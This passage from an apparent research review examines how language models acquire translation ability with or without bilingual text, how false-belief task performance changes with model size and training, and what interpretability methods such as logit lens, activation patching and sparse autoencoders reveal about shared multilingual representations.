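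When predicting Swahili, the model that ended with paired pages gained much more from the English sentences than the separate-pages model did, yet it scored only 1.5 BLEU. Evidently it could use an English text to predict a Swahili one but couldn't complete a translation prompt properly. Qorib and colleagues' pairs were single sentences labeled with the language names, much like an ordinary translation prompt, while Huang and colleagues' pairs were whole documents. This may be why ending with pairs worked so well for Qorib's team but so erratically for Huang's.

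The large gains from switching arrangements, such as the rise from 19.3 to 34.0, may have come partly from a change in the training schedule. For the last 20 billion tokens, Huang and colleagues restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. They also raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, then gradually lowered it. The models that didn't switch kept their original schedule. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model by itself, and both kinds of switch made the models better at predicting text in a single language.

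### Languages in disguise

Before GPT-3, researchers already wondered how a network could match sentences in two languages without translations to learn from. They had seen this ability in BERT, an earlier kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Google had trained one version on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages. When researchers used English examples to teach it a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, it could often do the same task in other languages.

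In 2020 Karthikeyan K and colleagues found that shared words contribute little to a model's ability to apply what it learns in one language to another. They replaced every character of English text with a symbol that occurred nowhere else, so that the disguised text kept its grammar and meaning but shared no words with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They trained BERT models on disguised English and one of these languages, then trained them on a task in disguised English and tested them in the other language. The models did almost as well as those trained on ordinary English. Mixing up the word order reduced performance more than disguising the words did, and deeper networks transferred more.

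Philipp Dufter and Hinrich Schütze took the idea further the same year. They trained small BERT models on the English Bible and a copy in which every token had a new ID. Because the copy was otherwise identical, they knew the correct match for every word. The models gave many of the matching words and sentences similar representations, even though the two versions shared no words. This mostly stopped when the researchers reversed the word order in the copy.

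The importance of word order suggests how the matching could work. Suppose a network learns from English that a word for an animal often comes just before a word such as "barked" or "slept". The disguised text has the same pattern. If the same parameters handle both versions, the network can reuse what it learned from the first by giving the disguised "dog" a vector similar to that of "dog". In a reversed copy, the animal word comes after the verb instead, so the network has to learn that pattern separately. In line with this explanation, Dufter and Schütze found less matching when the two versions had separate markers for a word's position in the sentence. They also found less in larger networks, which had enough parameters to learn each version separately.

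In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues found much the same with real languages. They trained BERT models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese. Removing every shared token only slightly reduced the models' ability to carry a task from one language to another, as did using different kinds of text for the two languages. Giving each language its own parameters throughout the network did far more harm, and sharing the upper layers mattered most.

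These results help explain why Shao and colleagues' model could match sentences without bilingual documents, but they don't show that it should be able to translate. BERT isn't designed to write text, and these experiments mainly tested whether a task learned in one language carried over to another, or whether matching words and sentences had similar activations. Disguised English is also an unusually easy foreign language, because every word has exactly one equivalent and the grammar is the same.

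Sharing parameters between languages can also change how a model represents a language it already has. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight further languages. They rotated the models' word maps to fit one another, then compared where 1,000 English concepts not used in the fitting lay on scales such as red to white. For example, "wedding dress" might lie nearer to red in a model that had also learned another language. Bilingual and English-only models differed more in where they placed the concepts than two English-only models with different random starting points did. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers.

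Mukherjee and colleagues couldn't match both the amount of English and the amount of training across the two kinds of model. They matched the English in one comparison, which meant training the bilingual models for twice as long. In the other they matched the amount of training, so the bilingual models were trained on half as much English. The effect appeared in both comparisons, which makes it more credible, but the study does not show that the changes help with translation.

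### Larger models, distant languages and leaky filters

The recent experiments used only small models. The removal experiment on PaLM suggested that larger models lose less when translations are removed from the training data, so the 54 percent fall in Shao and colleagues' study may overstate how much a large model depends on them. Testing this would take a lot of computing. Their twelve models took about 74,000 hours on A100 chips, and training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text would take roughly fifty times as much computing.

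Shao and colleagues tested only European languages in the Latin alphabet. Fu and colleagues worked with Chinese, but mostly with a model that could already translate it. Qorib and colleagues also used Chinese, but their models read very little of it apart from the added translations. Huang and colleagues used Swahili, which is written in the Latin alphabet, and their Swahili text was machine-translated from English. Nobody seems to have trained a model on large amounts of web text in a pair of languages like English and Korean, once with the bilingual documents and once without. If look-alike words help to make up for missing translations, removing those documents should reduce such a model's translation ability more than it does for models trained on French or Spanish.

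A more basic problem is that the filters may have missed some parallel text. Parallel documents made up about 0.3 percent of each of Shao and colleagues' 120-billion-token corpora, or roughly 360 million tokens. If the filter missed one in twenty of these documents, about 18 million tokens would remain, possibly enough for a few hundred thousand sentence pairs. A German article that gives the English for a single term in brackets would be particularly easy to miss, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that such articles help with translation. The 10.3 BLEU that remained after filtering could therefore come from separate texts, from translations that the filter missed, or from both.

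Qorib and colleagues did a smaller analysis that could help decide between these possibilities. They searched the training text of their model without added translations for Indonesian and Chinese words that had appeared within 2,048 tokens of their English equivalents. The model translated these words correctly more often than equally frequent words that had never appeared near a translation. However, the model could barely translate anything, and words that people often translate may be easier in other ways. Researchers could run the same search on the filtered text that Shao and colleagues used. If their models translated words that had never appeared near an equivalent about as well as words that had, overlooked translations would probably not explain the score.

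## When false-belief performance appears as models grow and train

For translation, researchers could delete the translated text from a corpus, retrain the model and measure what it lost. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, suggest that future work do something similar for theory of mind by training a model on text without the standard false-belief stories. Their own study and two related ones avoid retraining. They give one set of stories to models of many sizes, or to copies of one model saved at different points in its training. This can show how much text and how large a network the behaviour needs, and what comes before it, but not which texts a model learned from.

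### Sudden jumps

The smaller models in Kosinski's study solved none of his 40 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent of them. This fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Performance on an emergent task stays near chance as models grow, then climbs steeply past some threshold. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

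Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score a point, it will score 3 percent of the time when its chance of getting each digit right is 0.5, and 59 percent of the time when that chance is 0.9. Steady improvement on digits then looks like a sudden jump in addition. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by counting the wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly instead. When they added more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

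Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, replying that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no partial credit. But multiple-choice scoring is all or nothing too. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a wrong answer becomes a right one.

The choice of scoring method probably doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks the probability that models give to the correct answers in two sets of exam questions. This measure has no cut-off, yet it began to rise only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the range of scores by the median step between consecutive models. For four models scoring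 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the formula gives (90 − 5) / 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the leap from 20 to 90. The survey also lists French–English translation among the tasks where performance still jumps under other measures.

### Kosinski's eight stories

Kosinski's rule is very strict, because a model gets no credit for a task unless it handles all eight stories correctly. If it handles each story correctly with probability a, and its successes are independent of one another, the share of tasks it solves is

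a × a × a × a × a × a × a × a = a⁸

Taking the eighth root of a published score therefore gives the accuracy per story.

| Model | Tasks solved | Accuracy per story, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 5% | 0.69 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 20% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 75% | 0.965 |

On this calculation, the rise from 20 to 75 percent needs only a moderate improvement in accuracy per story, from 0.82 to 0.965, and the improvement before that was almost as large. A model can also score zero while doing far better than guessing. With an accuracy of 0.6 per story, it would solve 1.7 percent of tasks on average and have about an even chance of solving none of the 40, whereas guessing would get both prompts of a story right only a quarter of the time.

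The successes are unlikely to be independent, though, because the eight stories in a task share a container and a plot, so a model that misreads one will often misread another. In the extreme case, where all eight succeed or fail together, the accuracy per story would equal the share of tasks solved, and would have jumped from 0.20 to 0.75. A consistent mistake can also hide an improvement completely. A model that always treated the character as mistaken would get the false-belief stories right but fail the controls, and so solve no tasks. Kosinski's controls suggested that GPT-3-davinci-003 had some of this tendency. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that independence doesn't hold for the digits of a sum either, although their formula matched the published jumps fairly well.

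Kosinski's models also differ in more than size. GPT-4 had different training data and post-training from GPT-3, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's parameter count. To find out whether size matters, researchers need families of models whose size and training are public.

### Forty-one open models

In their first study, Trott and colleagues tested one closed model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. It favoured the right location in 74.5 percent of their 192 passages. Apparently the same model solved only 5 percent of Kosinski's tasks, so a model's score can depend heavily on the test and scoring rule.

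OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. In February 2026, Trott and colleagues published results for 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They first tested whether each model's log-odds depended on what the character had seen. The effect was statistically significant in 14 models (34 percent), and it went in the right direction in all 14.

Accuracy averaged 56.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.5 percent, the same as GPT-3. The base model did about as well as the instruction-trained versions.

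Trott and colleagues tested whether the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and instruction training predicted accuracy. Only the number of parameters was a significant predictor, and a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. The trend has clear exceptions. OLMo 2 13B did better than OLMo 2 32B, and in an additional test of seven larger models, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored highest, at 73.4 percent.

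People got 82.7 percent right, but this figure depends on who is included. In the first study, 1,156 people each completed one passage and then said where the object had been at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 for getting at least one of those locations wrong. Without exclusions, accuracy was 55.8 percent. Dropping only the responses that named neither location gives 73.1 percent, slightly below the best models. The exclusions seem reasonable, since three-quarters of the wrong answers about the object's location named neither place, a sign that people weren't reading. Still, the models' scores include every passage, and GPT-3 answered both location questions correctly for only 86 percent of passages.

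### What the models' probabilities leave out

Trott and colleagues mainly want to learn about people, specifically whether exposure to language could be enough to produce the answers they give. They first predict each person's answer from a language model's log-odds for the same passage, along with the order of the locations and the choice of verb. They then add whether the character saw the object move. This addition would not improve the prediction if the log-odds already reflected everything about the character's knowledge that influences people's answers.

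For all 41 models, adding what the character saw to the model's log-odds improved the prediction of people's answers. What the character saw also changed people's answers more than it changed any model's. The best model's log-odds accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

Trott and colleagues take this as a sign that human belief reasoning may depend on more than language, for instance on social interaction or an innate capacity. The evidence directly supports the narrower conclusion that these 41 models hadn't learned enough from their training text. A better model might pass the same test, and the researchers left out the leading closed models because little is known about how companies train them. But even the models they tested were trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. If children learn about beliefs from language,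 they must learn much more from each sentence than these models did, or also learn from something other than language.

### The effect of "thinks"

Half of the passages end with where the character "thinks" the object is, and half with where the character "goes to get" it. The word "thinks" made most of the 41 models more likely to choose the original location, where a mistaken character would look. It had the same effect on people, and the size of that effect was close to the middle of the models' range.

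This may be because people often write "thinks" about somebody they suspect is wrong. A model could learn this association from ordinary text without tracking what anybody has seen. So language statistics could be enough to explain the human response to "thinks", even though these models' statistics don't fully explain the response to what John saw.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 open models and found that the verb could largely determine the answer. The clearest example is OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining stage. The table shows how often each version chose the object's original location, which is correct in the false-belief passages and wrong in the true-belief passages.

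| Parameters | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief | "Goes to get", false belief | "Goes to get", true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

Most of these models' improvement on false-belief stories with "thinks", from 29 to 94 percent, was a growing preference for the object's original location. The 13-billion-parameter model also gave that location as its answer 81 percent of the time when the character had watched the object move. Anyone who tested the models only on the false-belief stories would miss this and conclude that theory of mind had emerged.

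Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger size improves performance on false beliefs and harms it on true ones, which matches the scores. The difference between the false-belief and true-belief columns is more informative, because a general preference for one location would raise both. With "goes to get", the difference grows from 2 points in the smallest model to 4, 44 and 58 as size increases. With "thinks", it is 4, 25, 13 and 33 points. The human average, 82.7 percent accuracy, corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. The larger models' answers therefore depend much more on what the character saw, especially when the sentence has no belief verb.

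A preference triggered by the word "thinks" can't explain a 58-point difference between passages that don't contain that word. Other cues might contribute, such as "watches", which occurs in the published examples only when the character sees the move. A model could have learned to associate "watches" with the new location.

On these figures, the 13-billion-parameter model got 64 percent right overall, about ten points lower than Trott and colleagues found. They tested the finished base model, which had gone through a second, shorter stage of pretraining, and the two teams calculated word probabilities differently. These differences make the exact percentages less reliable than the pattern.

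Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the model's answers by altering its activations. They subtracted the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct on "goes" passages from its activations on the matching "thinks" passages, and called the result a think vector. Adding this vector while the model read a "goes" passage made it do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. For each scenario, they calculated the vector from the other eleven, so it couldn't contain the answer. This is good evidence that the verb itself affects the answers, although one would expect this effect from a vector made by contrasting the two verbs.

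### What comes first in training

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Rivière and colleagues used them in June 2026 to follow three sizes of OLMo 2 and four of Pythia through training. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, and each OLMo 2 model trained on roughly 4 to 5 trillion in its main stage.

None of the Pythia models did better than chance overall, even with 12 billion parameters. Neither did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main training stage. A model seems to need both size and a large amount of training text. The earlier finding that only size matters came from an analysis of each factor separately, which could have missed their combined effect. The comparison is imperfect because Pythia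 and OLMo 2 also trained on different texts.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared false-belief performance with performance on a grammar test, in which the model has to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one. OLMo 2 7B scored above 80 percent on grammar within its first 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion, 12 times as many, to stay above chance on the belief passages, and even then its performance fluctuated. The ratio is 25 or even 250 by other figures they report, but grammar came much earlier by all of them.

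We would expect false-belief performance to appear late if very few words depend on false beliefs. If one token in 100,000 does, the model's first 300 billion training tokens included about three million such tokens.

The passages were probably not in the training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked up the passages' known web addresses in an index of the crawled pages behind OLMo 2 and found seven copies of pages at those addresses, none of which showed the passages. This part of the search could have missed copies at other addresses. However, the passages have nearly the same format as classic stories such as the Sally–Anne test, and the team suspects that OLMo 2 learned a stereotyped response from such material.

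Late in training, OLMo 2 13B suddenly became more accurate on false-belief passages without "thinks" and, at about the same time, less accurate on true-belief passages with "thinks". A shift towards the original location in its answers would produce both changes, so the rise alone isn't good evidence that the model had begun to track what the character knew.

### Who moved the wine?

A reader should understand what happened in a story before working out what a character believes, so Rivière and colleagues tested the models on plain facts of the scene. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. The models had to complete sentences saying where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage and who moved it to the fridge.

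OLMo 2 13B generally learned these facts before it improved on the belief passages, and it ended up scoring higher on the facts. It did best on the two locations. This order makes sense if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events, but would be surprising if the model had only memorised the answers to false-belief stories.

But the model did badly on one of the four questions, tending to name Marta as the person who had put the wine in the garage, although David had. The bias persisted through training and remained when the researchers worded the questions more uniformly. David is the character whose false belief the model seemed to predict so well, and he expects to find the wine in the garage because he put it there.

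The researchers also replaced David with Marta in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge, but OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Using "thinks" instead of "goes" multiplied the odds of the garage by about nine. The odds were also multiplied by about two and a half when David had been out of the room, though his absence should not affect what Marta believes.

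These errors count against the fairly generous explanation that the model succeeds by following the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A model following that rule would say Marta will look in the fridge. OLMo 2 13B seems instead to have combined several partial regularities: the word "thinks" suggests an error, an absent character suggests an error, and an error means the answer is the original location. Together these give the right answer about David, but they don't keep David's belief separate from Marta's.

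Scores alone can't rule out that the model had separate representations of the two characters but failed to use them in its answer. The finding also concerns one model of moderate size, so it may not apply to larger ones.

### Post-training

Van Duijn and colleagues had earlier suggested that post-training might improve theory of mind because it rewards a model for working out what a user wants, much as human society rewards people who cooperate. OLMo 2's post-training used instructions and preferences, as well as rewards for answers that a program could check.

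The results offer some support. Rivière and colleagues found that post-training clearly improved OLMo 2 13B's performance on false-belief passages without "thinks". They consider these passages the best test of belief tracking because neither the verb nor the object's real location points to the right answer. Performance on passages with "thinks" barely changed, so the bias towards mistaken beliefs remained.

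Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar improvement across their 17 models. Instruction training partly repaired the weakness on false-belief items without "thinks". In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller models gained most. But post-training did little for true beliefs, and made the 32-billion-parameter model noticeably worse at them. Post-training may again have shifted answers towards the original location. Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction training on overall accuracy across the 41 models.

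Models trained to reason were more accurate overall than the base models, but they depended even more on the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this training specialises models in the explicit form of the task at the expense of the other forms. Only two of the six model families included reasoning models, and the method may be unfair to them because it measures the probability of the next word without letting the model first write out the steps it learned to use. In Ackerman's game about objects in containers, many models did much better when they could reason in writing before acting.

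None of this suggests that post-training creates the ability. Before any instruction training, OLMo 2 13B was already among the best of the 41 models, and its answers depended on what the character had seen.

### Why large assistants score higher

The best score of 74.5 percent is well below GPT-4's nearly perfect performance on false-belief questions in the study by Strachan and colleagues, partly because the tests differ. OLMo 2 32B got 98 percent of its false-belief passages right when they contained "thinks", so even an open model with a strong bias can score very well if the test contains enough stories in which that bias gives the right answer. The 192 passages give equal weight to stories in which the bias leads to a wrong answer, and they are hard enough that attentive people got about one in six wrong.

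These studies had models complete a sentence, whereas instruction-trained models usually answer questions. Rephrasing the passages as questions made little difference for the 21 such models that Trott and colleagues tested. Average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 percent, and the best models didn't improve.

GPT-4 still differs from the open models. Because of Kosinski's controls, it could not have solved most of his tasks by nearly always choosing the mistaken belief. It must have been much better than OLMo 2 at telling a character who knew the truth from one who didn't, at least when the story made the difference plain.

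GPT-4's advantage may have come from size, more or better text, post-training or practice on similar tests. Accuracy rose with size among the 41 open models, but Llama 3 70B did no better than a model with a fifth of its parameters, so size alone is a doubtful explanation. Researchers would need GPT-4's training data and checkpoints to separate the other possibilities, and OpenAI has released neither.

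## What happens inside a model when it translates

A model that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents had similar activations for German and English sentences with the same meaning, yet it translated badly, so similar activations are not enough to explain translation. Researchers also need to know which activations the model uses to choose the next word. They can test this by changing some activations while the model runs and observing how its output changes.

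### Layers and attention heads

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector from a table it learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them:

new vector for token i = old vector for token i + f(old vectors for tokens 1 to i)

The function f differs from layer to layer. These running vectors are the activations that most of the studies below examine. The smallest model in Meta's Llama-2 family has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, and the largest has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers.

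Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head gives a weight to each token so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current vector. When a model translates "The book is in the box", for example, a head could carry information from "book" to the position where the French word for it comes next. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final vector by that token's stored vector, then turns the scores into probabilities.

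### English words in the middle layers

The vectors have the same length in every layer, so researchers can carry out this last step early and see which token is most likely at a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). About 90 percent of the model's training text was English and 0.13 percent was Chinese. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". The correct continuation is 花, Chinese for "flower".

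In the first 40 layers of the largest model, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the lens gave "flower" the highest probability, although no English word appears in the prompt. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

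The lens can only compare a vector with tokens, and English tokens may just be the closest ones, so its results don't establish that Llama-2 translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Suppose each vector had two numbers, the first for the meaning "flower" and the second for the language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. Let the stored vector for "flower" be (3, −1) and the one for 花 be (2, 2).

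| Layer | Vector | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Late | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |

In this example, the middle vector encodes a meaning without specifying a language, and the network never computes an English translation. The lens still assigns "flower" about 2.7 times the probability of 花.

Wendler and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind, in which the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words because the model has read so much English. They also found that the middle vectors pointed mostly in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next token, so the lens misses much of what the vectors contain. That extra content could matter when a model translates French "tu" and "vous" into German, since both become "you" in English. A model that passed everything through English words would lose the difference,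 but a vector close to "you" could still carry it.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Activation patching can show whether the network uses what the logit lens reveals, which the lens alone can't show. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied activation must have contained information that the later layers use.

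In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2's smallest model two translation prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. The model's output depended on which layer they copied.

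| Layer | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range the model produced "limone", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. The vector at the end of the first prompt already specified Italian but did not yet contain the concept of a book, so the model gave the Italian word for the other prompt's concept, lemon. The same pattern held on average over 200 pairs of prompts. Settling the language before the concept may be particular to translation, since another team found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

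These results are still compatible with a network that has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore took the vectors for "book" from prompts in five input languages, including Dutch, Chinese and Russian, and averaged them. If each vector is the sum of a shared concept c and a part lᵢ that depends on the language, the average keeps the concept:

(1/5) × Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/5) × Σ lᵢ

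When the researchers put the average of the vectors from several languages into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than it did with a vector from a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same language brought no such gain, so the variety of languages must have helped. If each language represented books in its own way, the average would have been unusable. The improvement also appeared in several other models, including Aya 23, which was trained to handle 23 languages.

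This is stronger evidence of shared meaning than the word maps that Conneau and colleagues matched. One of those maps had to be rotated before averaging "dog" with "chien" would give a meaningful result, but the vectors in these language models can be averaged as they are. However, the experiments used simple words such as "book" and "lemon". A German word like "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently, and choosing one noun is much easier than translating a paragraph.

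### Shared grammar and the opposite of small

Languages could also share grammatical information, such as whether a noun is plural. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of parts:

activation ≈ constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

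Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ measures how active it is. Most fᵢ are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to see what a feature responds to. For example, one feature might be active on plural nouns and another on past-tense verbs.

The researchers trained probes on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B to detect grammatical properties in 23 languages. For each property and language, they picked the 32 features that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When they removed the features that at least two languages shared, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61 percent, which they describe as close to chance.

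They then set a single feature to an artificial value while the models translated. This often turned a singular into a plural, or a present tense into a past, without changing other grammatical properties. But they chose the feature for each property by hand and usually had to push it well beyond its normal range, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Because the sparse autoencoders had learned mainly from English text, they may have missed features specific to Turkish or Hindi, in which case the true overlap would be smaller.

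*The Same but Different* reports evidence that models use the same circuit, or set of connected parts, for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites are active in all three languages, and they activate a feature for largeness. Other features track the language of the question and help select "large", "grand" or 大. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question, although they had to make the new features about six times as active as normal.

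The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This could help explain why removing translations from PaLM's training text reduced its translation quality much less at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. If a larger network reuses more of what it learns in one language for the others, it should need fewer bilingual pages to connect them. Dufter and Schütze found less matching between languages in larger networks, but the models they compared were small BERTs trained on a single book.

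### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Most of this evidence supports a shared space, but researchers disagree about how neutral it is between languages. In Llama-2, the representations in the middle layers are closer to English words than to French or Chinese ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness have stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages depend more on their own features. Both findings suggest that English is something like the default output.

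But grammatical features overlapped across languages about as much in Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English, as in Aya-23-8B, whose training data was more balanced. So an English-heavy corpus doesn't seem to be necessary for languages to share features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) tested this more directly by training models on different mixtures of languages. These models used nearly identical representations across languages and turned them into words of a particular language in their later layers.

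The two sets of findings are compatible, because a space can be shared and still lean towards one language. The models may lean towards English because they are trained on more English than any other language, or because English is probably the language that most incidental translations have in common. Nobody seems to have separated these two causes. A corpus with little English text but many bilingual pages that include English would help to distinguish them.

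### Heads that select the language

Translation also requires the network to switch to the right language and stay in it. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports that the attention heads that do this are largely different from those that match meaning. It ranks heads by how much they contribute to each task and compares the top 5 percent from each ranking. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, was only 0.13. Two groups of 100 heads with that ratio would have about 23 in common.

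When the researchers disabled the 1 percent of heads that matter most for the target language, the model could no longer write in that language. They also gave a base version of Google's Gemma 3 a prompt with no instructions or examples and added the missing information directly to the two groups of heads. Adding it to only one group led to characteristic failures.

This division could explain why Shao and colleagues' model, trained without bilingual documents, often failed to switch into German. The model may have developed heads that match meanings but only weak heads that select the output language.

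Another study of attention heads, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), groups the important ones by what they attend to when translating between Chinese and English. Source heads attend mostly to the words to be translated, indicator heads attend mostly to the language names and colons that show what the task is, and positional heads spread their attention evenly. These patterns suggest what a head does but don't prove it.

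Heads that matter for several languages may also do very general work. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) disabled 50 "retrieval-transition heads" in Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy on mathematics problems in four languages fell from 60.7 to 2.5 percent, while disabling random heads lowered it to 42.0 percent. Accuracy on the English problems fell from 73.2 to 2.8 percent, so these heads can't only move information between languages.

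### The interlingua hypothesis

An interlingua is a representation of meaning that is not tied to one language. Earlier translation researchers tried to build one into their systems. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that language models learn one on their own, and translate by converting a sentence into it and then producing the translation from it. A model would then have to be able to read and write each language, but would not need a separate procedure for each pair, such as Hindi to Polish.

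If so, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles each of the two languages, with little left over for the particular combination. The researchers measured BLEU for every pairing of 24 languages, 552 translation directions in all, and fitted

BLEU ≈ average + source term + target term

For example, if the average BLEU score is 20, a French source adds 3, and a German target adds 2, the formula predicts 25 for French into German. The formula accounted for 93 percent of the variance in BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B and 88 percent for Aya-23-8B.

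The two terms are the average BLEU scores for each source language and each target language, so they come from the same scores they are supposed to explain. The high percentages therefore mean that the scores follow a regular pattern, which need not come from skill in individual languages. To measure that skill, Brinton and colleagues used separate tests in 18 of the languages.

| Basis of the prediction | Llama | Aya |
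|---|---|---|
| Average BLEU of each source and target | 93% | 88% |
| Knowledge questions in each language | 74% | 51% |
| Choosing grammatical sentences | 29% | 24% |
| Predicting ordinary text | 5% | 0.2% |

Scores on the knowledge questions predicted fairly well. The figure in the last row is surprisingly low, given that the models were trained to predict text. Part of the reason may be that the measure is an average per token, which can make languages split into many small pieces look easier to predict than they are. Adding the product of the two languages' test scores to the formula improved the predictions by at most 0.4 percentage points.

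BLEU probably inflates the 93 percent figure. Because it counts whole words, translations into Turkish tend to score lower than equally good ones into English. The target-language term captures these differences regardless of how the model translates. For Llama, average BLEU varied about nine times as much across target languages as across source languages. Brinton and colleagues think writing a language may be harder than reading it, but accept that the difference could be an artefact of BLEU.

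A more serious difficulty is that exposure to translations could produce the same pattern. In PaLM's training text, the amounts of single-language and bilingual text had a correlation of 0.94. If Llama's training text is similar, the languages it reads and writes well are usually also those for which it has seen many translations, most likely paired with English. A model that had learned to translate entirely from bilingual pages, and went through English to get from Hindi to Polish, could also show a source effect and a target effect and little else. The formula is therefore evidence against a separate procedure for each pair of languages, but it can't show whether the model learned from bilingual pages or from separate texts.

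### Heads shared with other tasks

The second prediction of the hypothesis is that parts of the network that matter for translation should matter for tasks in a single language too. To find these parts, Brinton and colleagues took a correct translation r and measured how much more probable the model found it after the right source sentence than after a different one:

M = log p(r | right source) − log p(r | other source)

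They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each attention head contributed to M in all 56 translation directions between eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. In Llama, the most important heads were in layers 13 and 14, and several were among the top 20 in every direction. Disabling the ten heads that helped most with a given target language lowered BLEU roughly twice as much as disabling random heads from the same layers.

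Disabling these heads also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to the knowledge questions, again more than disabling random heads did. But the result for grammar was weak. In Llama, the preference for grammatical sentences fell by 0.092 without the translation heads and by 0.069 without random ones. In Aya, it fell less without the translation heads (0.026) than without random ones (0.045).

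The evidence for shared heads therefore rests mainly on the knowledge questions, which may not be a purely single-language task. A model that answers a history question in Hindi may well be using something it learned from English text. The heads' effects also varied greatly by task. Llama's most influential head had about eight times as large an effect on translation as on copying a sentence in the same language. Brinton and colleagues expect models to have some mechanisms specific to translation in addition to the shared space.

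### Learning Xhosa without translations

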